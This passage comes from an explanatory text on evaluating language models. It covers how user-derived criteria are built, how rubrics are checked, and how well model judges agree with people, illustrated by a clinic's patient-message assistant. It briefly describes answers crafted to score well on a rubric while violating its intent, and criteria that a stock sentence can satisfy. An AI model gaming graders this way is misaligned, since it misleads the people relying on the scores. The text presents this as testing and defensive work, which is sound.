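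A defender of general benchmarks could reply that a theory can supply the missing boundary. For instance, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory lists the parts of reasoning, and a designer can test each one. Tests built this way support a broader claim than GLUE does, but that claim depends on the theory. A reader who thinks reasoning includes something else, such as noticing that a question rests on a false assumption, can reasonably ask for more evidence.

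Most of the argument does not apply to narrow claims. Raji and colleagues criticise how people present benchmarks, and do not deny that benchmarks are useful. The claim "this model solves school mathematics problems in English that have a single number as the answer" describes a population that a designer can sample from, and so does "the assistant's answers to this clinic's adult patients pass our checklist". A few hundred well-chosen items can support either claim, with only ordinary statistical uncertainty remaining.

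The warning about moving from a narrow claim to a broader one still holds. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biological safety. If a model finds errors that someone inserted into published laboratory protocols, that is not direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap. The format also matters, since picking the capital of Laos from four options is easier than recalling it. The Oxford Internet Institute makes a similar point about medicine in its press release on the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), saying that passing a medical exam is only a small part of what doctors do.

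Batalis stresses that a well-designed evaluation may still not support the conclusion people want to draw from it. The usual remedy is another evaluation that covers what the first didn't measure. For example, a clinic's checklist might show that a model's answers contain every dose, but not whether patients take the right dose. To find out, the clinic's managers could interview thirty patients.

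## How can evaluation criteria be derived from the people who use a system?

Both of the clinic's definitions of clarity came from people who run the assistant, but patients may care about other things, such as whether an answer tells them when to worry. A *user-derived criterion* is a standard for judging a system's outputs that comes from the people who use, run or are affected by that system. People often discover what they want only when they see an output that lacks it, so simply asking them works less well than it sounds.

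Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem *criteria drift*. They came across it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

A developer starts with a prompt and the outputs that a model has produced from it, and then goes through five steps:

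1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as "no hashtags". The developer edits, deletes and adds criteria, and decides for each one whether a program or a language model should check it. Developers can also write the criteria themselves, or grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A candidate is either a short Python function or an instruction to a *model judge*, a language model that scores the outputs of language models. It returns "true" or "false".
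3. While the candidates run on all the outputs, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the developer's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks agree with the grades, separately and together.

Agreement has two parts. Coverage (C) is the share of the bad outputs that a check fails, and the false failure rate (F) is the share of the good outputs that it also fails. EvalGen combines them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is poor:

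alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. EvalGen's alignment score, which combines these two rates, was 0.66. On notes that a model had extracted from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed three checks instead of five. The result for product descriptions is encouraging, especially since EvalGen used only 16 grades. But the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so we can't tell how well an ordinary developer would have done.

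### Criteria change during grading

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine people who had built products with language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo while thinking aloud. The model had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence.

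Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags after noticing that some outputs contained "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

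Grading outputs therefore requires criteria that people can find only by grading outputs. Grading first helped the two participants who chose that option, but it didn't solve the problem, because people kept refining their criteria as they graded more. To be consistent with earlier grades, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, which made the grades more reliable but less valid.

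Participants also disagreed with each other in ways that the wording of their criteria didn't show. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one participant meant that the model should not extract Nike at all if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the character "#" and matched only the second participant's grades. When asked whether the checks agreed with their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

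Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, since participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. They compare this to the way courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Nine developers working for 40 minutes can't show what would happen after a month. But teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read more students' work, so the behaviour probably isn't specific to this tool or to GPT-3.5-Turbo. An evaluator should plan for at least one round of revision and regrade the early outputs afterwards.

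### Is drift learning or overfitting?

The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that a list with one common noun in it is still useful, which would mean they learned something about what they wanted. Or they may have got used to a model that makes this mistake and *overfitted* the criterion to the particular outputs in front of them. The new criterion and grades would be the same either way.

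Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria that people wrote before and after seeing model outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person read three requests from their field, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three models' responses to each request and added or changed criteria. Five language models did the same task.

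Some of the changes look like learning. One dietitian added a criterion against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after reading a response that recommended them. The dietitian already knew the objections to these diets, and the criterion applies to any weight-loss advice. Dietitians also wrote no criteria about whether a response was understandable until they saw the responses, and then wrote 4.2 on average. They surely already knew that patients have to understand advice, but they thought of it only when they read advice that was hard to follow.

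Other changes look more like overfitting. After seeing the responses, the experts, lay users and models wrote criteria that were more alike, often because they asked for features that the responses already had. One model added the criterion that a response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step. This describes one response to one equation, and a good hint for a different equation would fail it. If the response had contained an error, a criterion written this way could have required the error.

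*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in people. Fifteen practitioners at one company used the tool to write criteria for a model judge, compare its verdicts with their own and revise the criteria. Each did six tasks, and together they ran 131 evaluations, or about one and a half per task. When they scored outputs one at a time, 37% of their revisions made a criterion more specific. They saw summaries of only one article at a time, and some criteria stopped making sense for any other article. One required the summary to mention a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and the date.

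Participants sometimes changed their expected verdicts to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanations. One said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had. This may be learning too, since a judge can flag an invented detail that a person misses. But people also defer to confident explanations, and once they have changed their verdicts, their agreement with the judge is no longer evidence that the judge is right. Evaluators can avoid this by recording people's verdicts before showing them the judge's.

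When a user revises a criterion after seeing an output, an evaluator can check whether the user has learned something or overfitted the criterion to that output. The evaluator can ask for a reason that doesn't mention the output, such as "Patients can't stick to this diet", and then apply the revised criterion to outputs from other inputs and other models. If the user still agrees with the resulting judgements, the revision was probably worth making.

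Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if the budget allows, review outputs afterwards. Lay users should contribute while they try out the system, and models can draft routine criteria from the prompt alone. This fits with Shankar and colleagues' finding, because a first list can be useful without being complete. If the evaluator keeps that list, it also shows which standards people held before the outputs influenced them. Szymanski and colleagues have not tested the whole procedure in practice, or whether these criteria make scores more reliable.

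### Automating the step from feedback to criteria

Most users give feedback by complaining, clicking a thumbs-down or writing notes in a margin, and never write criteria themselves. Researchers have developed methods that turn each of these kinds of feedback into criteria, which they test on feedback the method has not seen.

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) derives metrics from people's open-ended comments on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as shopping on a website. A person reads the record of one attempt and writes one comment. GPT-4o splits the comment into *aspects*, each of which links a piece of the agent's behaviour to the feedback on it and marks that behaviour as good or bad. For example, one aspect links the complaint that the agent did not choose an iPhone 14 or 15 to the step where the agent picked "iPhone 16 Pro" from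 a menu. Another model groups similar aspects and turns each group into a metric with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.

AutoLibra then checks the metrics against the comments. A model judge rates every attempt as good, bad or not applicable on each metric, and another model matches the ratings with the aspects. *Coverage* is the share of aspects that match a rating with the same sign, which differs from coverage in EvalGen. *Redundancy* is the share of good or bad ratings that match nothing in the comments. AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics. Among the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, it picks the one with the lowest redundancy, then repeats the search with similar numbers of metrics.

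The best coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for two collections of web tasks. Zhu and colleagues held back 20% of the attempts, and coverage on these was less than 5% worse. This is good evidence that the metrics apply beyond the comments they came from. However, five of the researchers wrote the comments for every collection except one, so most of the held-back comments came from the same people as the rest, and other users might have complained about other things.

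The redundancy measure could also cause problems in a clinic. If the judge correctly detects a fault that no user mentioned, the measure counts the detection as redundancy, so the search tends to drop metrics for faults that users don't notice. It may also drop metrics for rare faults. For the social conversations, AutoLibra found metrics for only two of the seven dimensions experts had proposed, and missed, for instance, whether the agent followed social rules. Zhu and colleagues accept that the missing dimensions are still valuable.

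*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from feedback that contains no explanation, such as a thumbs up or down, a score from 1 to 5, or a record of whether programmers accepted suggested code. By default, a model writes 17 candidate metrics for the task. A search then selects the 30 most relevant metrics from these and a bank of 48 existing ones.

The next step is to find the combination of metrics that best tracks the human ratings. Let X be a table of standardised scores with one row per output and one column per metric, and let y be the list of human ratings. *Partial least squares*, a form of regression, looks for the weights w that solve

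w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)², where w has length 1.

Xw gives each output a single weighted score, and AutoMetrics chooses the weights that make this score vary as closely as possible with the ratings. Ordinary regression becomes unstable when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings or when the metrics overlap, and both are common here. AutoMetrics then keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and removes any model-written metric with a negative weight.

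Ryan and colleagues measure success with Kendall's τ, which is the share of output pairs that the metric and the people order the same way minus the share they order differently. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics reached a τ of 0.38 on product descriptions, which means agreement on 69% of pairs if there are no ties. A judge that simply received the human annotators' instructions reached 0.27. AutoMetrics also had the highest τ on the other four tasks with Qwen3-32B, but sometimes by very little, as with travel plans (0.37 against 0.35). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its τ for travel plans was −0.03, worse than the simple judge's 0.20.

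In three larger data sets, the results stopped improving at about 80 ratings, which a single clinic could collect. But the failure on travel plans shows that an evaluator has to check the combined score against separate ratings before using it. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics made with one model work less well when another model applies them, so a new judge requires new metrics. The weights show only what correlates with high ratings, which may be length rather than clarity.

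*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) derives a rubric from comments that an expert has attached to particular passages. A model first drafts the rubric from these comments. Each criterion includes when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and examples. Another model receives the rubric and a passage on which the expert commented, predicts the comment, and lists the criteria it used. A judge compares the prediction with the real comment and scores the prediction from 0 to 10. A third model reads the mismatches and the criteria behind each one, then adds, splits, rewrites or merges criteria. After ten rounds, the researchers choose the version that does best on a validation set and test it on new documents.

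Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined version. It was 3.97 when the model was shown the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric. However, only two of the nine tasks use real comments, and the gains there were much smaller, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For the other seven, Yoshida and colleagues had a model write the comments from an existing rubric, so there was definitely one to find. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, came from one of these seven tasks. A real expert may comment on whatever seems worst that day, and no rubric could predict such comments well.

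The method still has the practical advantage that people can read the resulting rubric. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, including one against literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. A supervisor could read the nine in a few minutes and cross out any they don't hold. This check is useful because, according to a model judge, refinement slightly increased the number of inappropriate criteria on the six tasks with a reference rubric, although it also recovered more of the reference criteria. All three methods depend on model judges at several points, and whether those judges apply criteria correctly is a separate problem.

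### From patients' comments to the clinic's criteria

The clinic can follow the same steps without any of this software. Before looking at the assistant's answers, a nurse and a pharmacist write down what a clear answer to each common type of message must contain. Then, after each answer, the clinic asks the patient one question, "Was anything hard to follow or missing?" If 150 patients reply, the managers pick 30 of them at random and set their comments aside unread.

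Two members of staff split the other 120 comments into aspects and find the part of the answer that each aspect refers to. "Very friendly, but do I stop the old tablets?" contains two aspects. The first is about politeness, so it doesn't count towards clarity, and neither does a complaint that the answer took two days. Without the clinic's definition of clarity to guide these decisions, the staff would end up with criteria for general satisfaction. They then group the remaining aspects into themes and write a criterion for each theme.

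| Comment | Theme | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Do I stop the old tablets?" | Current treatment | An answer that adds or changes a medicine says whether to continue the ones the patient already takes |
| "It says call if it gets worse. Worse how?" | When to get help | An answer that tells the patient to watch for problems names the signs and says whom to call |
| "I read it three times before I found the time of my appointment" | Order | The answer to the patient's question comes in the first two sentences |
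| "What is a fasting sample?" | Medical terms | The answer explains each medical term where it first appears |

The criteria should be neither too narrow nor too broad. "Says to stop the amoxicillin" is too narrow because it fits only one answer, and "tells the patient what to do" is too broad because each nurse would have to decide what it means. Each criterion should also come with a good and a bad example, preferably about different illnesses. When Zhu and colleagues removed the examples from AutoLibra's metrics, coverage fell by up to 30%.

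The managers can now test the criteria against the comments they set aside. A nurse who has not read these comments applies the criteria to the 30 answers the comments refer to. Someone else splits the comments into aspects and counts how many match the nurse's verdicts. If 36 of 50 aspects about clarity match, the criteria cover 72% of what these patients noticed about clarity. With so few aspects, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 58% to 83%, and the uncertainty is slightly greater than this range suggests because some patients contributed several aspects.

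To help explain this figure, the staff can compare it with the criteria's coverage of the original 120 comments. If the criteria cover 95% of those, they probably follow them too closely, and the staff should make the criteria more general. If they cover 75%, the criteria carry over well to the new comments but some themes are missing. The staff can then read the 14 unmatched aspects and might find, for example, that several patients were confused because the answer contradicted the leaflet in the medicine box. They can add a criterion about this, but they will need new comments to test it, since they have now used the 30 they held back.

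The nurse will also have failed some answers for reasons that no patient mentioned. A program that minimises redundancy might delete the criteria behind these failures automatically. The pharmacist should review the answers before the staff delete anything, because a criterion may be too strict or the patients may have missed a real fault.

### Threats to validity, with remedies

The criteria depend on who was asked. Shankar and colleagues studied developers who answered a Twitter post, and Ashktorab and colleagues studied employees of one company. Even within that company, people disagreed about what makes an invitation to an office party "inclusive". Some wanted it to mention every culture's holidays, others wanted it to mention none, and one person cared whether the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. Ashktorab and colleagues advise everyone involved to agree on what such a word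 means before a model judge applies it. The patients who answer the clinic's question will mostly be those with time and good English. The clinic could telephone twenty patients who didn't reply, with an interpreter where necessary, and check whether the same themes come up. If groups want different things, the managers have to decide between them openly or allow different answers for different patients, because an average of their preferences may suit nobody. Another clinic's patients may need different criteria.

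What people say they want (their *stated preferences*) may also differ from what their behaviour suggests they want (their *revealed preferences*). A patient may ask for full explanations and then read only the first two lines. Behaviour can be ambiguous, since a patient who doesn't phone back may have understood the answer or given up. It can also be hard to predict. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, the τ between AutoMetrics and programmers' decisions to accept or reject code was only about 0.15 with either judge. The remedy is to collect both kinds of evidence about the same answers. The clinic could ask thirty patients what they thought of an answer and then test their understanding with the telephone interview. If patients like long explanations but make more mistakes after reading them, length belongs in a measure of satisfaction, not clarity.

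Patients usually can't spot factual errors. An answer can be clear and still give the wrong dose, and no number of positive comments would reveal the error. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, lay users wrote no criteria about the safety of diets before or after seeing the responses, while dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 before and 2.0 after. Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) point out in *EVALAGENT* that people leave criteria unstated because they lack the expertise to think of them or consider them too obvious to mention. The clinic should therefore have the pharmacist judge accuracy separately, and never let a high clarity score make up for a wrong dose.

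Where no expert is available, written guidance can partly take their place. Wadhwa and colleagues' system turns a request into search queries, finds instructional web pages, filters them for expertise and relevance, and extracts criteria from their advice. Human annotators found these criteria less obvious than those a model had written without searching (0.58 against 0.78), but also slightly less useful (2.46 against 2.67 out of 3). They are therefore better used alongside other criteria than in place of them. The clinic could extract criteria by hand from a published guide to writing for patients.

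Finally, criteria may fit only the outputs of one model. If the clinic's current assistant never uses tables, no patient will complain about them and the criteria won't cover them, even if the supplier later installs a model that puts every answer in a table. To reduce this risk, the staff can collect comments on answers from two or three models and on some that nurses wrote. They should also keep dated versions of the criteria. When the model changes, they can ask patients about a few dozen new answers, revise the criteria if necessary, and score the same fifty answers with both versions. Otherwise, the managers couldn't tell whether a rise from 70% to 80% came from a better assistant or from easier criteria.

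## Can rubrics and model judges apply the criteria faithfully?

The clinic now has criteria from its patients, but it still has to apply them to thousands of answers. Nurses are expensive, so a model judge will usually do this. Errors can come from the rubric, which may be vague or give points for the wrong things, or from the judge, which may misapply a good rubric. The clinic should check the two separately, because rewording the rubric may not correct a judge's bias.

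### Choosing the form of a rubric

Raters score each criterion separately with an *analytic* rubric and make a single overall judgement with a *holistic* one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that educational researchers have found holistic rubrics faster to use but less informative. If a nurse gives a model's answer an overall score of 3 out of 5, the developer can't tell whether the wording was poor or the dose was missing.

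An analytic rubric helps only if the rater judges each criterion separately. Human raters are prone to the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences the score on every criterion. The judges in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore saw one criterion at a time. It is unclear whether models are more prone to the halo effect than people. In the planned analysis of *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, twelve model judges showed more halo on average than trained human raters (0.26 against 0.15). On a common scale, however, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set of essays. Scoring one criterion at a time is a sensible precaution with both models and people, though it requires more calls to the model.

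Rubrics also differ in scope. A rubric for one question can require the paracetamol dose for a 50 kg patient, whereas a rubric for a whole domain can only ask for "all relevant clinical facts", so the judge has to know what they are. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, also point out that the specific kind requires an expert to write a new rubric for every question. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compromise for financial work by deriving general criteria for each occupation from documents that its practitioners wrote. These supply 60–70% of the criteria for a new task, which they estimate cuts the work per task from about four hours to 35 minutes. The clinic could similarly keep one list for all answers and add a few required facts for each type of message.

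### Does each criterion belong, and how much should it count?

In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to find out whether experts think an item belongs in a test. Each of N experts says whether the item is essential, and n_e of them say yes. The *content validity ratio* is

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

With ten experts, nine votes give (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8 and six votes give 0.2. The ratio is 0 if half the experts vote for the item and negative if fewer do. Suppose the clinic asks ten nurses, pharmacists and patients about its criteria. "States the dose" might get 1.0, and "uses the patient's name" might get −0.6. With a panel this small, one changed vote moves the ratio by 0.2, so small differences don't mean much. The ratio also doesn't show whether the list is missing a criterion.

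Aich and colleagues used the ratio to check the weights in 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional and programming tasks. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, criteria with more weight tended to have lower ratios. However, the panel was five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so the result shows only that some experts disagree with a model about what is essential. A few negative correlations would also arise by chance. The finding is a good reason to check a rubric's weights, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics are weighted wrongly.

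They also measured the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. The average was 95%. For example, in a rubric with twenty equally weighted criteria, an answer that omits only the dose would still score 95%.

Aich and colleagues also list nine ways in which a rubric can fail. The clinic's rubric could have any of them:

| Fault | Example |
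|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The answer is pleasant to read" |
| Ungrounded verification | "The dose is correct", when the judge can't see the prescription |
| Several requirements in one | "Names the dose and the warning signs" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about whether to continue current medicines |
| Misalignment | "Thanks the patient for the message" |
| Rigidity | "Contains the words 'call us'", which rejects "phone the clinic" |
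| Redundancy | Two criteria about unexplained medical terms |
| Hackability | "Mentions when to get help", which one stock sentence can satisfy |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Three points for the greeting and one for the dose |

To test whether measurements can identify these faults, they inserted the first eight into the rubrics, making 720 faulty versions, and calculated 17 measures for each. A simple classifier used the measures to identify the fault in 75.0% of the versions with half their criteria corrupted. A language model that read the rubrics identified the fault 56.7% of the time. The classifier had an advantage because it had information about how each measure had changed from the original rubric. But the model also recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound, so asking a model whether a rubric is sound seems unwise.

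### Can a generated rubric replace an expert's?

Since experts are expensive, many evaluators have a model write the rubric. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues tested whether such a rubric can replace an expert's. They took 105 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with expert-written criteria, and had three models write a rubric for each. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions, then edited its answers as little as possible to make them pass every criterion, or fail every criterion, in either the expert's rubric or a model's. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the edited answers with the other rubric.

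For edits that improve an answer, they calculate

transfer = (criteria passed after the edit − criteria passed before) / criteria failed before

where all the criteria belong to the rubric that the edit did *not* target. If an answer failed five expert criteria, and satisfying the generated rubric fixes one of them, transfer is 20%. For edits that make an answer worse, they calculate the share of passed criteria that it loses.

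| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Answers lose 55–70% of the expert criteria they had passed |
| Fail the expert rubric | Answers lose 40–65% of the generated criteria they had passed |
| Pass the generated rubric | Answers gain 11% of the failed expert criteria with Opus-5's rubrics, and show no clear gain with the other two models' |
| Pass the expert rubric | Answers show a clear gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

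A generated rubric could therefore show the clinic that answers got worse after a change of model. But if the developer rewrites the assistant's instructions until the assistant scores well on such a rubric, the answers may be no better by an expert's standards. The usual comparisons, such as how similar the criteria are in meaning, made all three sets of rubrics look moderately good and did not show this difference.

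An edit that breaks every criterion ruins the answer, which would then score lower on almost any medical rubric. However, Skalnes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed one criterion at a time. When they fixed a generated criterion that an answer had failed, nothing improved on the expert rubric in 82–87% of cases. When they broke one that it had passed, the expert rubric was unaffected in only 47–57% of cases. This difference between fixing and breaking criteria did not appear for two of the other models whose answers they tested. Some of the low transfer may come from the experts' personal preferences. Comparing two experts' rubrics for the same question would show how much transfer to expect at best.

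Organising criteria into a tree may help a model write a better rubric. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared flat lists with trees, in which a model splits a broad quality into narrower ones until each can be judged alone. The study used 1,500 cases from HealthBench and RubricBench, which both have expert criteria. With one judge, trees covered 57.4% of the expert criteria and single flat lists covered 52.2%. But building a tree takes several model calls, and when the researchers used the same number of calls to generate repeated flat lists, these averaged 56.8%. With another judge, the figures were 43.9% for trees, 42.1% for single lists and 41.1% for repeated lists. The advantage of trees is small, and changing the judge affected estimated coverage much more than changing the structure did.

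They also tried choosing criteria by how they behave. For 750 pairs of answers, they preferred criteria that separated strong from weak sample answers and on which two judges agreed. Without a check on meaning, 17.8% of the selected criteria were invalid for the task. A criterion such as "Has more than 100 words" might separate good answers from bad ones at the clinic, and judges would agree on it perfectly, but length isn't part of clarity. Using both checks raised agreement with people's preferences from 48.1% to 49.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

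A hastily generated rubric can make a judge less accurate. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, a judge chose correctly in 63.1% of cases without a rubric and 58.6% with one written from the question alone. On a set of difficult conversations, the same kind of rubric raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.5%. Qian and colleagues' full method, which combines trees with both checks, reached 64.3% on JudgeBench and 68.2% on the conversations. These mixed results are a reason to compare a judge's accuracy with and without any rubric that is added.

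### Does the judge notice when a criterion is broken?

Qian and colleagues took answers that met every expert criterion, edited them to violate particular ones, and asked model judges which criteria the edited answers failed. When the edit broke a single criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified exactly the right one in 26.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 33.9%. Showing the judges each criterion's place in the tree of criteria raised these figures to 30.8% and 37.3%. Letting them skip whole branches that looked fine did not help, because a judge that wrongly skipped a branch missed every violation in it.

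These figures look worse than they are, because a single false alarm anywhere in the rubric counts as a complete failure. A judge that is right about each of twenty criteria 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all twenty right in only about 36% of cases (0.95²⁰). But if the clinic's developer uses the verdicts as a list of things to fix, the list will often contain an error. One remedy is to make the judge cite evidence for every verdict, which people can check. RULERS, a system described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), works this way.

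Weights mattered much less in another of their experiments, where weighting and grouping the same criteria and verdicts differently changed agreement with people's preferences by less than two percentage points. That experiment concerned which of two answers people prefer overall, and weights can still matter a great deal when one missing detail makes an answer dangerous.

### Comparing a judge with people

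The usual check is to have people and the judge score the same outputs and count how often they agree. Suppose a nurse and a model judge each rate 100 of the assistant's answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse passes | 85 | 5 |
| Nurse fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds excellent. But each of them passes 90% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they never read them. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes the expected agreement 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

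κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The 0.90 (p_o) is how often the nurse and the judge actually agreed, and the 0.82 (p_e) is how often they would have agreed by luck alone. The Brennan–Prediger kappa, used in the review of 445 benchmarks, assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick each option equally often, and would give 0.80. Cohen's kappa suits the clinic better because it accounts for how rarely the raters fail an answer. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the nurse 90% of the time but have a Cohen's kappa of 0.

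The table also shows that the judge missed half of the answers the nurse found unclear, which can't be seen from kappa alone. The clinic should report this figure too, since the purpose of the exercise is to find unclear answers.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three sets of human-labelled comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the judge with the highest kappa (agreement corrected for chance) agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap, which was 34 to 41 percentage points across the judges, to chance agreement. Chance can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common. The agreement figure also leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, which probably accounts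 for much of the gap, so evaluators should calculate both figures from the same outputs.

They also found that a judge's rank depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A judge that does well in someone else's study may therefore do badly at the clinic.

### When several verdicts are defensible

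A nurse rating an answer for clarity may think that "take it with food" is clear enough for most people but could confuse someone who eats only in the evening. If the form allows only "pass" or "fail", the nurse has to choose one, and we may learn little about the answer from that choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy* and shows that it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong model judge.

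Suppose that, of 100 nurses grading an answer, 40 consider only "pass" reasonable, 30 consider only "fail" reasonable, and 30 consider both reasonable. If those last 30 choose at random, about 55 nurses will pass the answer. A model judge might split in the same proportions over repeated runs but always choose "fail" when both grades seem reasonable. It would then pass the answer 40% of the time and appear to disagree with the nurses, although it differs only in how it breaks ties.

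Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both people and model judges for every verdict they consider reasonable, then comparing the two sets of answers. Across eleven rating tasks, the usual method of asking for a single verdict sometimes selected a judge that performed about 30% worse than the one their method chose. In a task on toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second from last when raters had to pick one verdict, but Mistral Small was the best judge when the comparison used all reasonable verdicts. These models are old, but the problem comes from the rating form, so it would affect newer models too.

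An easier remedy is to add a third option, "could be either", with instructions on when to use it. The clinic can then decide how to treat these answers. For medicines, it might treat an answer as unclear if any reasonable patient could misread it. Guerdan and colleagues think whoever uses the scores should make this decision, because a rater who has to choose makes it without saying so, and perhaps differently each time.

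### Agreement for the wrong reasons

People and model judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. Earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both. If nurses and a judge both prefer answers with tidy bullet points, their agreement will be high even if patients understand these answers no better. Adding more judges may not help. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels that other models had produced, and all 14 missed 26% of the invalid ones. Most of those models are now outdated, but any group of judges with similar training could miss the same errors.

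A judge may also respond to length instead of clarity. Comparing its judgments with people's won't reveal this if the longer answers in the sample are also clearer, but editing the answers will. The clinic can remove the dose from a clear answer and check that the judge fails it on the dose criterion and no other, then pad an answer with sentences that add no information and check that its judgments don't change. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a harder test in which an attacker reads the rubric and tries to write answers that score well but violate what a criterion was meant to capture.

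### Which biases persist?

*Position bias*, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, has become small in some judges but not all. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.99, but it repeated the same position bias each time. The team tested the judges in March and April 2026 with built-in reasoning switched off, so the same models might do better with it on.

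An average position bias near zero can hide many unstable verdicts, because preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to choose a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Norman and colleagues had found a bias of only 3.7 points for GPT-OSS-120b, though on different material. Evaluators who compare pairs should run both orders and report how often the verdict changes.

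*Verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers, seems to have declined. Across the 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded about 0.01. This result comes from one rubric and from pairwise comparisons, so the clinic still needs to try the padded answers.

A model judge's scores can depend on the numbers given to a rubric's levels as well as on their descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions. Once converted back to the original scale, the scores should have differed only by random variation, but every judge tested was affected to some degree. Marking each criterion as pass or fail may avoid this problem.

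Judges may also favour their own outputs (*self-preference*). Labels naming the author of an answer can bias judges in either direction, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates. The clinic can remove such labels and choose a judge from a company that doesn't supply the assistant's model.

### A procedure for the clinic

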